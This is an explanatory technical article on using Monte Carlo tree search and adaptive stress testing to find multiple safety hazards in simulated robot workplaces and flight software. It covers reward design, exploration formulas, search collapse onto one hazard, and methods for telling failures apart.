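# Finding several distinct hazards with one Monte Carlo tree search

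## How a tree search looks for hazards

Monte Carlo tree search is an algorithm for choosing a sequence of actions when there are too many sequences to try them all. It became widely known through computer Go. Safety engineers connect it to a simulation of a machine, let it control the people, vehicles or weather around that machine, and reward it for causing accidents. An accident in the simulation points to a flaw, which the engineers can repair while the machine is still being designed. Researchers have run reward-driven searches of this kind on collision avoidance software for aircraft, self-driving cars and industrial robots.

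A machine can have several flaws, but a search that has learned to cause one accident tends to cause it again. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) encountered this problem in a simulated factory, described in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*. Their robot cell also illustrates the whole method and is small enough to describe in full.

### The search problem

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. Where people and robots share a space, safety depends instead on laser scanners, speed limits, and light curtains, which are rows of light beams that detect anyone who steps through them. A mistake in setting these up can leave a worker within reach of a moving arm. Safety standards therefore require a hazard analysis before such a system goes into operation. Analysts still do this mostly by reasoning, experience and checklists, according to Huck's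 doctoral thesis, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (2024), which grew out of the robot-cell work.

To hand part of the job to a computer, Huck and colleagues describe it with five items, $\langle S, U, A, \phi, s_0 \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of simulator states. A state covers the worker, the robot and the other safety equipment.
- $U$ is the set of unsafe states, meaning every state in $S$ that violates a safety condition the user has written down.
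- $A$ is the set of actions open to the simulated worker.
- $\phi$ is the transition function. It takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns the next state, $s' = \phi(s,a)$. The simulator does this calculation.
- $s_0$ is the start state.

The task is to find actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$ that lead from $s_0$ to a state in $U$. The formulation assumes that the robot system always responds the same way to the same human behaviour, so an engineer can replay any accident the search finds.

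This is hard because nobody has a list of the states in $U$. The engineers can easily write "no contact while the robot is moving" and check any given state against that rule, but they don't know whether the worker can reach a state that breaks it, or by what route.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this task falsification. They distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification needs only one counterexample, and Huck likewise defines the goal of hazard analysis as finding "at least one" behaviour that leads to an unsafe state. A search that stops after one collision has therefore solved the problem as stated, even if the cell has four other flaws.

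### The robot cell

In the 2020 cell, a robot stands on a U-shaped table and moves parts from one side to the other. Workers can approach through a field monitored by a laser scanner or through a light curtain at the back. Fences close off the rest. Both sensors send the robot a stop signal, but the signal is delayed and the robot needs time to brake. In the correct layout, no worker can reach the robot before it stops.

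Huck and colleagues then spoiled the layout in three ways, one for each test scenario. They narrowed the scanner field, they shifted the robot so that its elbow stuck out into the maintenance bay, and they took away part of a fence. Their unsafe states were

$$U = \{\, s \mid v_R > 0,\ d_{HR} = 0 \,\}$$

where $v_R$ is the speed of the fastest robot joint and $d_{HR}$ is the distance between human and robot.

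The virtual worker has five walking motions (forward, and turns of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and six upper-body motions (upright, and various ways of bending). Each action combines one of each, which gives 30 possible actions. Including arm movements would have multiplied that number, so the simulator instead checks whether the robot is within reach of the worker's arms. An episode, meaning one simulated sequence from the start state to its end, has at most eight actions of 0.2 seconds each. That makes $30^8$ possible sequences, or about 656 billion. Each search could run up to 200 episodes.

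The short episodes limit which hazards a search can find in a cell. Eight actions take 1.6 seconds, and the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, so no episode can carry the worker further than about 2.6 metres. Even a good search cannot reach a flaw on the far side of the cell. The authors used two start points, one for the first flaw and one for the other two, and argued that a real user would also pick sensible places to start.

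With 200 episodes against 656 billion sequences, the search needs more guidance than a yes or no at the end of each episode. It gets this from a risk metric, a number that tells it how close a state is to being unsafe. The 2020 metric starts from a safety index,

$$c_S = (d_{HR}^2 + 1)\, e^{-v_R}$$

which is large when the robot is slow or far away. After each action except the last, the search receives a reward of $1/c_S$. If the episode runs to its last action without an unsafe state, it receives a penalty of $-c_S$. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the reward is about 0.5 when the worker is 2 metres away, 1.4 at 1 metre and 2.7 on contact. An episode therefore earns something for bringing the worker near a fast-moving robot, even if the two never touch.

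### The four steps

The search stores its experience in a tree. The root is the start state $s_0$, each edge is an action, and each node is the state that results. In practice, the program identifies a node by the list of actions that led to it, so two routes to the same state end at different nodes. Each episode has four steps. The simulator then returns to $s_0$, and the next episode begins with a slightly larger tree.

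The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the search follows actions it has tried before, and at each node $s$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that past episodes collected after taking $a$ at $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it took $a$ there. The user sets the constant $c$. The first term favours actions with high average rewards, and the second gives a larger bonus to actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited a node 100 times. An action it has taken 50 times gets a bonus of 0.3, while one it has taken twice gets 1.5, so the search will pick the rarer action unless its average reward is worse by more than 1.2. The constant $c$ therefore has to suit the scale of the rewards. If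 typical rewards are in the hundreds, a bonus of 1.5 will rarely affect the choice.

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), a follow-up study with six workplaces and 36 combined motions, gives the second term without the logarithm, as $c\sqrt{N(s)/N(s,a)}$. It cites *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) for the algorithm, but that paper has $\log N(s)$ in both its equation and its pseudocode. Huck's thesis also has the logarithm. Since the robot-cell studies used the software of Lee and colleagues, the 2021 version is probably a misprint.

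Copying the formula without the logarithm would produce a different algorithm from the standard one. If the average rewards of two actions differ by exactly $c$, a search with the logarithm will have tried the worse action about nine times after 10,000 visits. Without the logarithm, it will have tried that action about 2,200 times, and that share of visits won't shrink as the search continues. The search would therefore spread its episodes far more widely, which might help it find several hazards.

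The second step is expansion, in which the search adds a new action and a new node to the tree. In the textbook version it must try every action at a node once before it can choose among them. With 30 actions, the first 30 episodes would go on trying each opening move once, and each opening move would then need another 30. Progressive widening avoids this. The search adds a new action at $s$ only if

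$$|X(s)| < k \cdot N(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $X(s)$ is the set of actions it has already tried at $s$, $|X(s)|$ is how many there are, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the user sets. Otherwise it goes back to an action it knows and applies the selection formula. New actions thus enter slowly, as visits to the node build up.

The drawback is that some actions may never enter the tree. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the root can hold at most 15 actions after 200 visits, and adding a thirtieth would take more than 841 visits. Half of the worker's possible first actions would stay outside the tree for the whole search. Huck and colleagues (2021) do not report values for $k$, $\alpha$ or $c$, which a reader would need to judge how much of a workplace the search could have covered.

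The third step is the rollout. The worker acts at random from the new node onwards, with every motion equally likely, until an unsafe state occurs or the episode reaches its last action. Early in a search the tree is only one or two actions deep, so most of each episode is rollout. Lee and colleagues point out that the best sequence of a whole search will probably turn up in a rollout, whose steps the tree doesn't store. Their program therefore keeps a separate record of the single highest-scoring sequence so far and returns that sequence at the end.

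The fourth step is the backup, which passes the episode's rewards up the tree. For each action that the episode took inside the tree, the search adds one to $N(s,a)$ and then makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{q - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

where $q$ is the sum of the rewards from that action to the end of the episode. This is just a way to keep a running average. If four episodes through an action averaged 1 and a fifth brings 6, the new value is $1 + 5/5 = 2$.

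Implementations vary. In the thesis, Huck backs up the highest risk that the episode reached instead of the sum. In an erratum to the thesis (2024), Huck also notes that some descriptions of the algorithm put the rollout before the expansion. A more important difference is where episodes start. The 2020 study compared MCTS1, which begins every episode at $s_0$, with MCTS2, which after a certain number of episodes commits to the most promising action and starts from the resulting state. Once MCTS2 has committed to walking towards the light curtain, it can no longer try sequences that begin with a turn the other way, so it can no longer find hazards that only those sequences expose.

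### Adaptive stress testing

The software behind the robot-cell studies was first used to test an aircraft collision avoidance system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues studied how aircraft carrying a prototype of a new system, ACAS X, could still come dangerously close to each other. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search controlled the simulation through its random seeds, the numbers that determine each "random" event. It returned to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the beginning. There are too many seeds to try each one, so the search needed progressive widening. In the robot cell, each seed stands for one of the worker's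 motions.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. In the notation of the 2018 paper, $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ (a gust of wind, say, or a pedestrian's step), $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The search should make the product of all the $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as large as possible, on condition that the path ends in $E$. The reward has three cases:

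- a constant $R_E$, zero or positive, if the episode ends in a failure
- $-d$ if it ends without one, where $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how far the episode was from failing
- $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third case favours likely paths. The miss distance in the second case lets the search distinguish a narrow escape from an uneventful flight. The general reward formula in the 2015 paper omits the miss distance and gives every episode without a failure a reward of minus infinity, but the paper's diagram of the ACAS X tests shows the miss distance as an input to the reward.

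Likelihood matters because a failure is almost always possible in traffic. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no control system could prevent the crash. An engineer would learn very little about the system from a list of such crashes. But Lee and colleagues do not grade failures by severity, and once their search has found one, the likelihood term directs all further optimisation towards making the path more likely. A second flaw that needs a less likely path scores lower, so the reward steers the search away from it.

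Huck and colleagues dropped the likelihood term because, as they explain in a footnote, they wanted to find hazards regardless of their probability. Huck adds in the thesis that a probability model of worker behavior would need a great deal of data and would hold only for the task the data came from. Dropping the term makes sense for a factory, where a gap in a fence needs repair even if workers rarely lean through it. But the search may then return contortions no worker would ever perform, so a person has to decide which results are realistic.

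### Episodes, unsafe states and hazards

An unsafe state is a moment in the simulation, and a hazard is the flaw that makes such moments possible. Huck takes this distinction from ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as one in which the hazard actually endangers someone.

A toy example from the thesis shows how many episodes can end in the same collision. A worker moves one square at a time on a grid, and a robot stands three squares ahead. The robot monitors the squares around it, but after detecting someone it takes as long to stop as the worker takes to move two squares. A worker who walks straight ahead spends two steps in the monitored area, so the robot stops in time. A worker who goes two squares left, three forward and two right crosses only one monitored square and reaches the robot while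 it is still working. This is the only unsafe state on the grid, but the worker could first step left and back once, or five times, and each variation would be a new episode with the same collision. In the real simulator, the number of unsafe states grows too, because a single gap in a fence allows contact at many points along the robot's path, so fifty collisions in a log file may all come from one gap.

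The word "run" has two meanings here. Huck uses "simulation run" for a single episode, whereas a "test run" in the 2020 study is a whole search of up to 200 episodes that share one tree. The second meaning is the one that matters for finding several hazards.

### One hazard at a time

Huck and colleagues (2020) write that their method "can only find one hazard at a time". The search stops when it reaches an unsafe state, and the user replays the sequence to see what went wrong. To find another hazard, the user has to change the safety measures, update the simulation and search again. Huck and colleagues call this procedure impractical, although it keeps the search from finding the same hazard repeatedly, which they describe as a problem of local minima. They list searching for "multiple hazards in one run" as future work and expect it to require changes to the tree search itself.

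Their experiments could not have tested such a search, because each scenario contained only one planted flaw. The six workplaces tested by Huck and colleagues (2021) also had one flaw each, but a second form of the problem appeared there. One search settled on a collision too gentle to count as unsafe and missed the real hazard. Huck and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not yet suitable for problems with local optima or for scenarios with several hazards. They leave open how to stop it from finding the same hazard repeatedly while missing others that may be more critical.

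## Why one tree settles on one hazard

Repeating one hazard and settling on a near miss have a similar cause, even though the first fills the log with accidents and the second leaves it empty. In both cases, tree search sends most of its episodes wherever earlier episodes scored best.

### An example with two branches

Suppose a simulated worker can begin by walking left or right, and each side holds one hazard. Episodes in which the worker goes right earn 0.3 more on average. The constant $c$ in the selection formula is 0.5, and the budget is 1,000 episodes.

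Because the exploration bonus of an action shrinks with every visit, the search switches between the two actions in a way that keeps their totals (average reward plus bonus) roughly equal. If $n$ is the number of episodes that go left, then at the end of the run

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{n}} \approx 0.3 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{1000-n}}$$

which gives $n \approx 15$. The other 985 episodes go right.

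Suppose 2% of the episodes on the left expose the hazard there. The chance that at least one of 15 episodes exposes it is $1 - 0.98^{15}$, or about 26%. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode would have sent about 500 episodes left and almost certainly found the hazard.

Running more episodes helps very little, because visits to the weaker branch grow only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the left branch gets about 23 visits and the chance rises to 37%. A 95% chance takes 148 visits, which would require more than $10^{23}$ episodes. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) has the same logarithm in its bound on how much reward a search loses by trying worse actions in a tree two levels deep. Raising $c$ to 2 would work better here (about 120 visits in 1,000 episodes, and a 91% chance), but a user can't work out the right value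 in advance without knowing the gap between the branches.

The example treats the 2% as fixed. In a real tree, the search learns inside the left branch, so if the risk metric rises on the way to the hazard, later episodes there have a better chance than earlier ones. Fifteen episodes are too few for much of this learning when each node offers 30 actions. The example also assumes that "left" is in the tree, which progressive widening does not guarantee.

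### What an average hides

The 0.3 gap in the example could exist even if the right side were harmless. Suppose every episode on the right ends in a near miss worth 0.5, while on the left 2% of episodes end in an accident worth 1 and the rest score 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.02, so the search goes right, where no accident can happen. Even one accident in 15 episodes on the left would raise the average there to only 0.07.

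Chess programs have a similar problem. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied how UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the standard version of tree search, which uses the selection formula with the logarithm, handles "shallow traps". These are moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few turns. If only one reply wins and dozens of others are harmless, the average over many sampled games makes the losing move look fine. Ramanujan and colleagues found that such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. They gave evidence that UCT cannot identify these traps and spends much of its time searching far deeper than necessary. Minimax, an older method that checks every reply to a certain depth, does identify them.

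A hazard search has the same weakness as a chess search, even though it has no opponent. A hazard may occur only if a worker leans through a gap at exactly the right moment, just as a chess player may have only one winning reply. Most similar sequences are safe, and the tree stores their average result.

### Likelihood, early commitment and stopping

Adaptive stress testing widens the gap between hazards by rewarding likely paths. Suppose two flaws cause equally bad accidents, but one needs a gust of wind that is 100 times less likely. Its path scores lower by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the average rewards of the two branches differ by that much, then with $c = 0.5$ and 1,000 episodes the search will try the rarer branch once and never return, because the bonus for an action it has tried once reaches only 1.3. This result should suit a user who wants the most likely accident, but a user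 who wants a list of flaws will get only one of the two.

Committing early to an action, as MCTS2 did, is more drastic. In the two-branch example, a search that commits to the right branch after 50 episodes never visits the left branch again.

The 2020 search stopped at its first unsafe state. In their later study, Huck and colleagues ended only the current episode at that point. The program logged the collision force, the affected body region and the action sequence, then started the next episode. This allows the search to find more hazards, but two difficulties remain.

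One reason is that an accident can keep the search from reaching hazards beyond it. If a robot hits the worker just inside the light curtain, the episode ends there. The search can only find a flaw deeper in the cell by a route that avoids that collision. If there is no such route, it can't find the second flaw until someone repairs the first.

The other difficulty is that the selection formula can choose an accident's whole sequence again after it has entered the tree. Because the simulator is deterministic, repeating the simulation produces no new information. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, point out that an algorithm in a deterministic environment could avoid visiting a final state twice. That would remove exact copies, but not the many near copies in which, say, the worker bends a little earlier before the same collision.

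### The sensor mat

The clearest case of a search settling on a near miss comes from one of the six workplaces in the 2021 study. Fences enclose a robot cell on three sides, and a sensor mat on the floor at the open front stops the robot when someone steps on it. The mat is too narrow, so a worker can walk around either end and reach behind the fence into the cell.

Both routes lead to contact with the robot, but only the left one leads to an unsafe state. Huck and colleagues counted a contact as unsafe if the estimated collision force exceeded the limit that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets for the affected part of the body. On the left, the worker meets a fast-moving part of the robot, which produces a force above that limit. On the right, the worker can only reach the robot close to its base, where it moves slowly.

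Tree search found the hazard on the left in nine of ten runs. Huck replayed the other run with the same random seed. In that run, the simulated worker had learned to go around the right end of the mat and kept producing the gentle collision.

The reward explains why this was attractive. An episode that reaches an unsafe state earns a constant $R_E$, which is zero or positive. An episode that reaches its last action without one earns $-1/c_D$, where $c_D$ is the danger level of the final state. For a contact, $c_D$ is the collision force divided by the limit. When the worker is within 1.5 metres of the robot but not touching it, $c_D$ is the same ratio for an imagined collision, multiplied by $e^{-d_{HR}}$ and capped at 1. In all other safe states it is 0.01. Some typical values are:

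| Final state of the episode | Danger level $c_D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worker more than 1.5 m away, or behind a barrier | 0.01 | −100 |
| Worker 1 m away, imagined collision exactly at the limit | 0.37 | −2.7 |
| Contact at 50% of the limit | 0.5 | −2 |
| Contact at 90% of the limit | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Contact above the limit (unsafe) | more than 1 | $R_E$, zero or more |

Moving from the far side of the cell to a gentle contact adds almost 99 points, and moving from that contact to the real hazard adds another 1.1 points plus $R_E$, a constant whose value Huck and colleagues do not give.

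Averaging makes this worse. Suppose that eight out of ten episodes on the right end in a contact at 90% of the limit, and the other two end far from the robot. On the left, five out of ten end in an unsafe state and five end far from the robot. With $R_E = 0$, the right side averages about −21 and the left side −50. The search would favor the right side because its average is 29 points higher, even though half of the episodes on the left ended in an unsafe state. With rewards like these, the average mostly measures how reliably the worker ends up near the robot. For the left side to get even 15 of the 320 episodes in a run, $c$ would have to be about 60.

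A large $R_E$ would reverse the order. With $R_E = 100$, the left side in this example averages 0. But the search receives $R_E$ only after it has reached an unsafe state, so no value of $R_E$ can guide it to a hazard it hasn't yet found.

In the thesis, Huck advises building the risk metric from the same quantities as the safety condition and avoiding metrics that stay flat over large areas. The metric for the mat scenario met the first recommendation, since it and the safety condition both used collision force. It still misled the search, because the contact on the right really is the most dangerous thing a worker can do on that side of the cell. An example metric in the thesis has an even smaller step at the limit. It scores every contact as 1 plus the force ratio, so a contact at 90% of the limit scores 1.9 and one at 110% scores 2.1.

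The mat case shouldn't count too heavily against tree search. A random search missed the same hazard in four of ten runs. Over all six workplaces, tree search missed the hazard in one of 60 runs and random search in seven, so the risk metric helped more often than it hurt. The mat was also the hardest workplace for both methods. Tree search needed 132 episodes on average to find the hazard there, and between 15 and 83 in the other five. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a search will get stuck. One miss in ten is compatible with a true miss rate from below 1% to about 45%.

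### When near misses pay better than accidents

In the mat scenario, an accident scored higher than a near miss, but Huck also describes a case in which the reward discouraged accidents. A mobile robot had to deliver parts on a factory floor where people were working. Ceiling cameras tracked the workers, and the robot's controller predicted their movements and planned a path around them. If that failed, laser scanners at the front and back of the robot triggered a stop. A simulated worker tried to cause collisions in which the relative movement of human and robot exceeded a critical limit.

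This worker chose a speed and a turning rate at every time step. Because both are continuous, Huck used proximal policy optimisation instead of tree search. This is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a behaviour rule step by step. The worker learned under two rewards, one that added up the risk at every time step and another that gave the highest risk of the episode once, at the end.

When the reward was summed over time steps, the worker learned to provoke one near-collision after another. A real collision would have earned more at that moment but ended the episode, and with it all further rewards. Suppose a near-collision earns 1 per time step and a collision earns 5. A worker who collides immediately collects 5, while one who keeps up near-collisions for 20 steps collects 20. Huck calls this reward hacking, meaning that a learner gets a high reward without achieving what its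 designer wanted. With the other reward, the behaviour almost disappeared.

Tree search can have the same problem because it also compares sums of rewards. The 2020 robot cell gave a reward after every action, so the search could favor keeping a worker near the robot without a collision, unless the reward for a collision was large enough to make up for the rewards lost from the remaining steps. The 2021 reward avoids this problem because it is zero until the episode ends.

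Fixing the reward did little for variety. Both versions of the learned worker caused many more critical collisions than a worker who moved at random. In one collision, the worker waited for the robot to pass and then stepped into a gap between its two scanner fields. But Huck reports only a minor improvement in the diversity of the collisions. A search can therefore get past near misses and still keep finding the same accidents.

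### What the UCT guarantee covers

UCT has a proof of convergence. The logarithm in the selection formula keeps growing, so the search eventually revisits any action it has neglected. According to Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, after an initial period the search follows only the best branch, apart from a number of exceptions that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result for tree search with progressive widening, which approaches the best solution as the number of episodes increases.

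This guarantee is the wrong one for finding several hazards, because the theory measures performance by regret, the reward a search loses by not always taking the best path. Every episode spent on a second, lower-scoring hazard adds to the regret. A search that ends up repeating its highest-scoring accident has therefore converged as the theory predicts.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the initial period can last. Coquelin and Munos built a tree in which it lasts extremely long. The tree is $D$ steps deep, and at each node the search can stop or continue. With $D = 10$, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.9, stopping after one step gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 after nine steps. Continuing to the end gives 1. Each step towards the best outcome lowers the reward for stopping, so the search spends its time on the branches that stop early. The worker at the sensor mat faces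 a mild version of this problem, because walking around the mat can mean moving away from the robot first.

According to Coquelin and Munos, the number of episodes UCT needs before it first reaches the reward of 1 is at least of the order of $D-1$ nested exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots))$. They also analysed a variant that explores more because it uses the square root of the visit count instead of the logarithm. For $D = 20$, they give a minimum of $10^{156837}$ episodes for this variant.

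That number is wrong. It comes from applying the inequality $n_{d-1} \geq n_d^2/D^4$ once for each level, where $n_d$ is the number of visits to the node $d$ steps along the best path. Each application squares the previous result, so the exponents of $D^4$ should add up as $1 + 2 + 4 + \ldots$, but the paper has $1 + 2 + 3 + \ldots$. With the correct exponents, the minimum for $D = 20$ is less than one episode, so it imposes no constraint.

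Orseau and Munos report an oversight in the original proofs, but their new proofs support the same general conclusion and again give nested exponentials for UCT. For the variant with more exploration, the regret can reach $2^{2^{D - O(\log D)}}$, and the same holds for the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors. Because the $O(\log D)$ term is unspecified, this formula gives no usable number for a tree only eight or twelve actions deep. An experiment in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) is more informative at that size. On a tree adapted from the one by Coquelin and Munos, UCT began to have trouble at a depth of 10.

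For someone testing a robot cell, UCT's worst case is a poor guide to its ordinary performance. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026) describes UCT as an algorithm that works well on problems with a certain structure but can be much worse than uniform sampling on others. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), UCT consistently beat minimax at chess when neither method had any specific knowledge of the game, despite the shallow traps. In each of the six robot workplaces, tree search needed fewer episodes than random search. But all of these comparisons concern finding one good answer, so they don't show how well UCT finds a second hazard after it has found the first.

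### Thousands of failures in a flight computer

A large number of failures can hide the problem. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested part of a commercial flight computer still in development. The component takes a list of waypoints and wind conditions and predicts the aircraft's path, including its turns. A failure occurred when the predicted length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. The search placed up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and chose the wind at each one.

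Moss and colleagues gave each method 5,000 episodes:

| Method | Failures | First failure at episode |
|---|---|---|
| Routes sampled from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

Tree search caused a failure in about 88% of its episodes. For roughly the first 500 episodes it behaved much like random sampling, and Moss and colleagues suggest that the risk metric was only a noisy guide to how close a flight plan was to failing. The search then began to exploit the failures it had found, and nearly every episode after that must have failed. If the metric gave little guidance early on, chance largely decided which failures the search found first and then repeated. A run with another seed might have settled on a different kind of failure.

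The reward for a severe failure was so large that the exploration bonus was negligible beside it. Moss and colleagues used $\log p - d$ for an episode without a failure and 100 times that amount for a failure, where $p$ is the likelihood of the flight plan and $d$ is the miss distance, which is negative for a failure. Suppose $\log p$ is −200. A flight plan with $d = 400$ then scores −600, while a severe failure with $d = -900$ scores 70,000. The exploration constant was 10, so even after 5,000 visits to a node, an action tried there only once would get a bonus of about 29.

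The formula also penalizes mild failures. With the same likelihood, a failure with $d = -50$ scores −15,000, much worse than not failing at all, so the search would tend to avoid flaws that cause only small errors. Moss and colleagues note that their reward may not suit other problems.

Moss and colleagues also changed the rollouts so that, halfway through each one, the program inserted the best action found so far instead of a random one. They credit this change with speeding up the discovery of failures. It also meant that many otherwise random flight plans shared an action.

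Moss and colleagues don't say how many flaws the 4,394 failures exposed. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Others, which only tree search found, had two waypoints very close together. In one example the waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn overshot its end by about 3 nautical miles. The two patterns could come from separate faults or from a single fault in how the software handles very short distances. Moss and colleagues warn that some failures may have "only minor differences between them". The number of failures sets an upper limit on the number of hazards but gives almost no other information about it. Random sampling found only five failures, but those five could in principle have been more varied than the thousands from tree search.

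Moss and colleagues wanted to find likely failures, and exploiting a known failure is a sensible way to make it more likely. The 88% result is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of how thoroughly the software was tested.

The cross-entropy method got stuck in a different way. It draws a batch of flight plans from a probability distribution, keeps the best ones, fits the distribution to them and repeats. It converged to a local minimum even though Moss and colleagues had started it with waypoints close together, which should have made failures easier to find. Its average miss distance was 626, compared with 407 for random sampling, so its flight plans were on average further from failure than random ones. Any method that concentrates on its own best results can get stuck, not just tree search.

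### Signs of collapse in a search log

A log can reveal most of these problems if it records every episode, not only the best one. For each episode, the log should contain the full action sequence, the final score, the highest risk reached, and whether the episode ended in an unsafe state. For a collision, it should also record the location, force and body region.

The visit counts at the root are a good place to start. In the two-branch example, one action had 985 of 1,000 visits. A distribution this skewed means the search has barely examined the alternatives. Listing the first actions that never entered the tree is also useful, since progressive widening can leave out a large share of them without warning.

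When the search repeats one hazard, the failure rate jumps and then stays high, as it did after about episode 500 in the flight computer. The sequences after the jump usually share their first few actions, and the collisions cluster around one place and one body region. Exact duplicates are easy to count, and each one is a wasted episode in a deterministic simulator.

If a search has settled on a near miss instead, its scores climb and then level off just short of the value for an unsafe state. With the reward from the sensor-mat study, a long series of episodes would score about −1.1, and the list of unsafe states would be empty. Someone who reads only that list may conclude that the cell is safe. If the reward adds up risk over time, high totals from episodes that run to their full length without an accident suggest reward hacking.

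These signs don't prove that the search missed a hazard, because a cell with only one hazard would also produce a log full of similar collisions. An easy check is to run a random search with the same number of episodes. If it finds an accident in a place where the tree search recorded none, the tree search has missed something. If it finds nothing new, that is only weak evidence that the tree search found everything, because random search missed hazards in the robot workplaces more often than tree search did.

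## Deciding when two failures are different hazards

A search log records failures, but its readers want a list of hazards. Someone has to set a rule for which failures count as the same hazard, and should do so before the search starts. The number of hazards found depends on this rule. Any bonus for finding something new also depends on it, and will steer the search toward failures that the rule classes as different.

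One of the workplaces in Huck's thesis shows how far failures can outnumber hazards. A worker fetches parts from a storage table, places them in front of a robot and starts the robot at a control panel between the table and the robot. A laser scanner should stop the robot when the worker approaches. Huck planted two flaws: the stop takes effect too late, and a second start button runs the robot in an override mode that ignores the scanner. The worker's ten basic actions can form 17,441 feasible sequences, of which 22 were unsafe in an abstract model of the workplace. According to the text of the thesis, simulation confirmed all 22, but the results table has 21.

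The 22 unsafe sequences came from two flaws, or about eleven per flaw. A tester who counted sequences would report 22 hazards instead of two, and a search that found half of the sequences could have missed one of the flaws. As future work, Huck suggests clustering unsafe behaviours that share a cause.

Testers have four main ways to decide whether two failures are different hazards. They can compare the actions in the two failures, the paths the simulator produced, a few chosen features of each failure, or the repairs that would prevent them.

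### Comparing the actions

The first method needs only the list of actions in each episode. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, start from four basic errors that a worker can make:

- inserting an extra action
- omitting an action
- substituting one action for another
- swapping two neighbouring actions.

The error distance between two sequences is the smallest number of these errors needed to turn one into the other. In the paper's example, the normal workflow is walk, pick up, wait, walk, place, wait.

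| Sequence | Errors | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
| walk, pick up, wait, walk, **wait, place** | one swap | 1 |
| walk, **wait**, wait, **pick up**, **wait**, wait | three substitutions | 3 |

All sequences in the study have the same length, so after an omission an arbitrary action fills the empty place at the end. If the worker forgets the first wait, the result might be walk, pick up, walk, place, wait, walk, where the final walk is the filler. The definition counts this as one error. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which compares strings of text using the same four changes, is 2 because it also counts the filler. Huck and colleagues calculated their distances with an existing program for comparing strings, so some of their values may be higher than their definition implies.

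They used the distance to rank sequences by how far they stray from the normal workflow, on the assumption that small deviations are more likely than wildly erratic behaviour. They did not use it to tell hazards apart, and it would not work well for that. The control-panel workplace shows why. The workflow rules in the thesis allow all three of these sequences, and each can end with the worker's hands at a running robot:

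| | Actions |
|---|---|
| A | normal start, draw back hand, walk to table, pick up part, draw back hand, walk to panel, walk to robot, place part |
| B | override start, then exactly as in A |
| C | walk to table, pick up part, draw back hand, walk to panel, walk to robot, place part, draw back hand, walk to panel, override start, draw back hand, walk to robot, pick up part |

A and B differ by one substitution, so their distance is 1, but they expose different flaws. In A the scanner stops the robot too late, and in B it doesn't stop the robot at all. B and C expose the same flaw, the override button, but their distance is 8 because turning B into C means deleting the first two actions and adding six at the end.

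No cut-off can sort these three correctly. Any cut-off high enough to put B and C together will also put A and B together.

Two failures with an error distance of zero can still come from different flaws. In Huck's model, each sequence also has continuous parameters, such as the worker's walking speed and the exact spot where they put the part down, and the error distance ignores these. One worker might reach the robot by walking faster than the delayed stop allows for. Another might do the same actions slowly but put the part in the wrong place and get hit on the hand.

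### Comparing the simulated paths

The actions are only the input to a simulation. Corso and colleagues write the relationship as $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of disturbances that the search chooses and $\mathbf{s}$ is the resulting path, a series of states. Comparing paths instead of actions removes differences that have no physical effect. It can also reveal differences that don't appear in the actions. The worker moves the same way in A and B, but in A the robot may already be braking at contact. A path could therefore separate the two if it includes the robot's speed, but not if it contains only the worker's position.

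The difficulty is choosing a distance. Lee and colleagues' paper on adaptive stress testing discusses a search method that must judge how close two states are. They point out that it is unclear which distance to use when a state has many variables of different types and scales.

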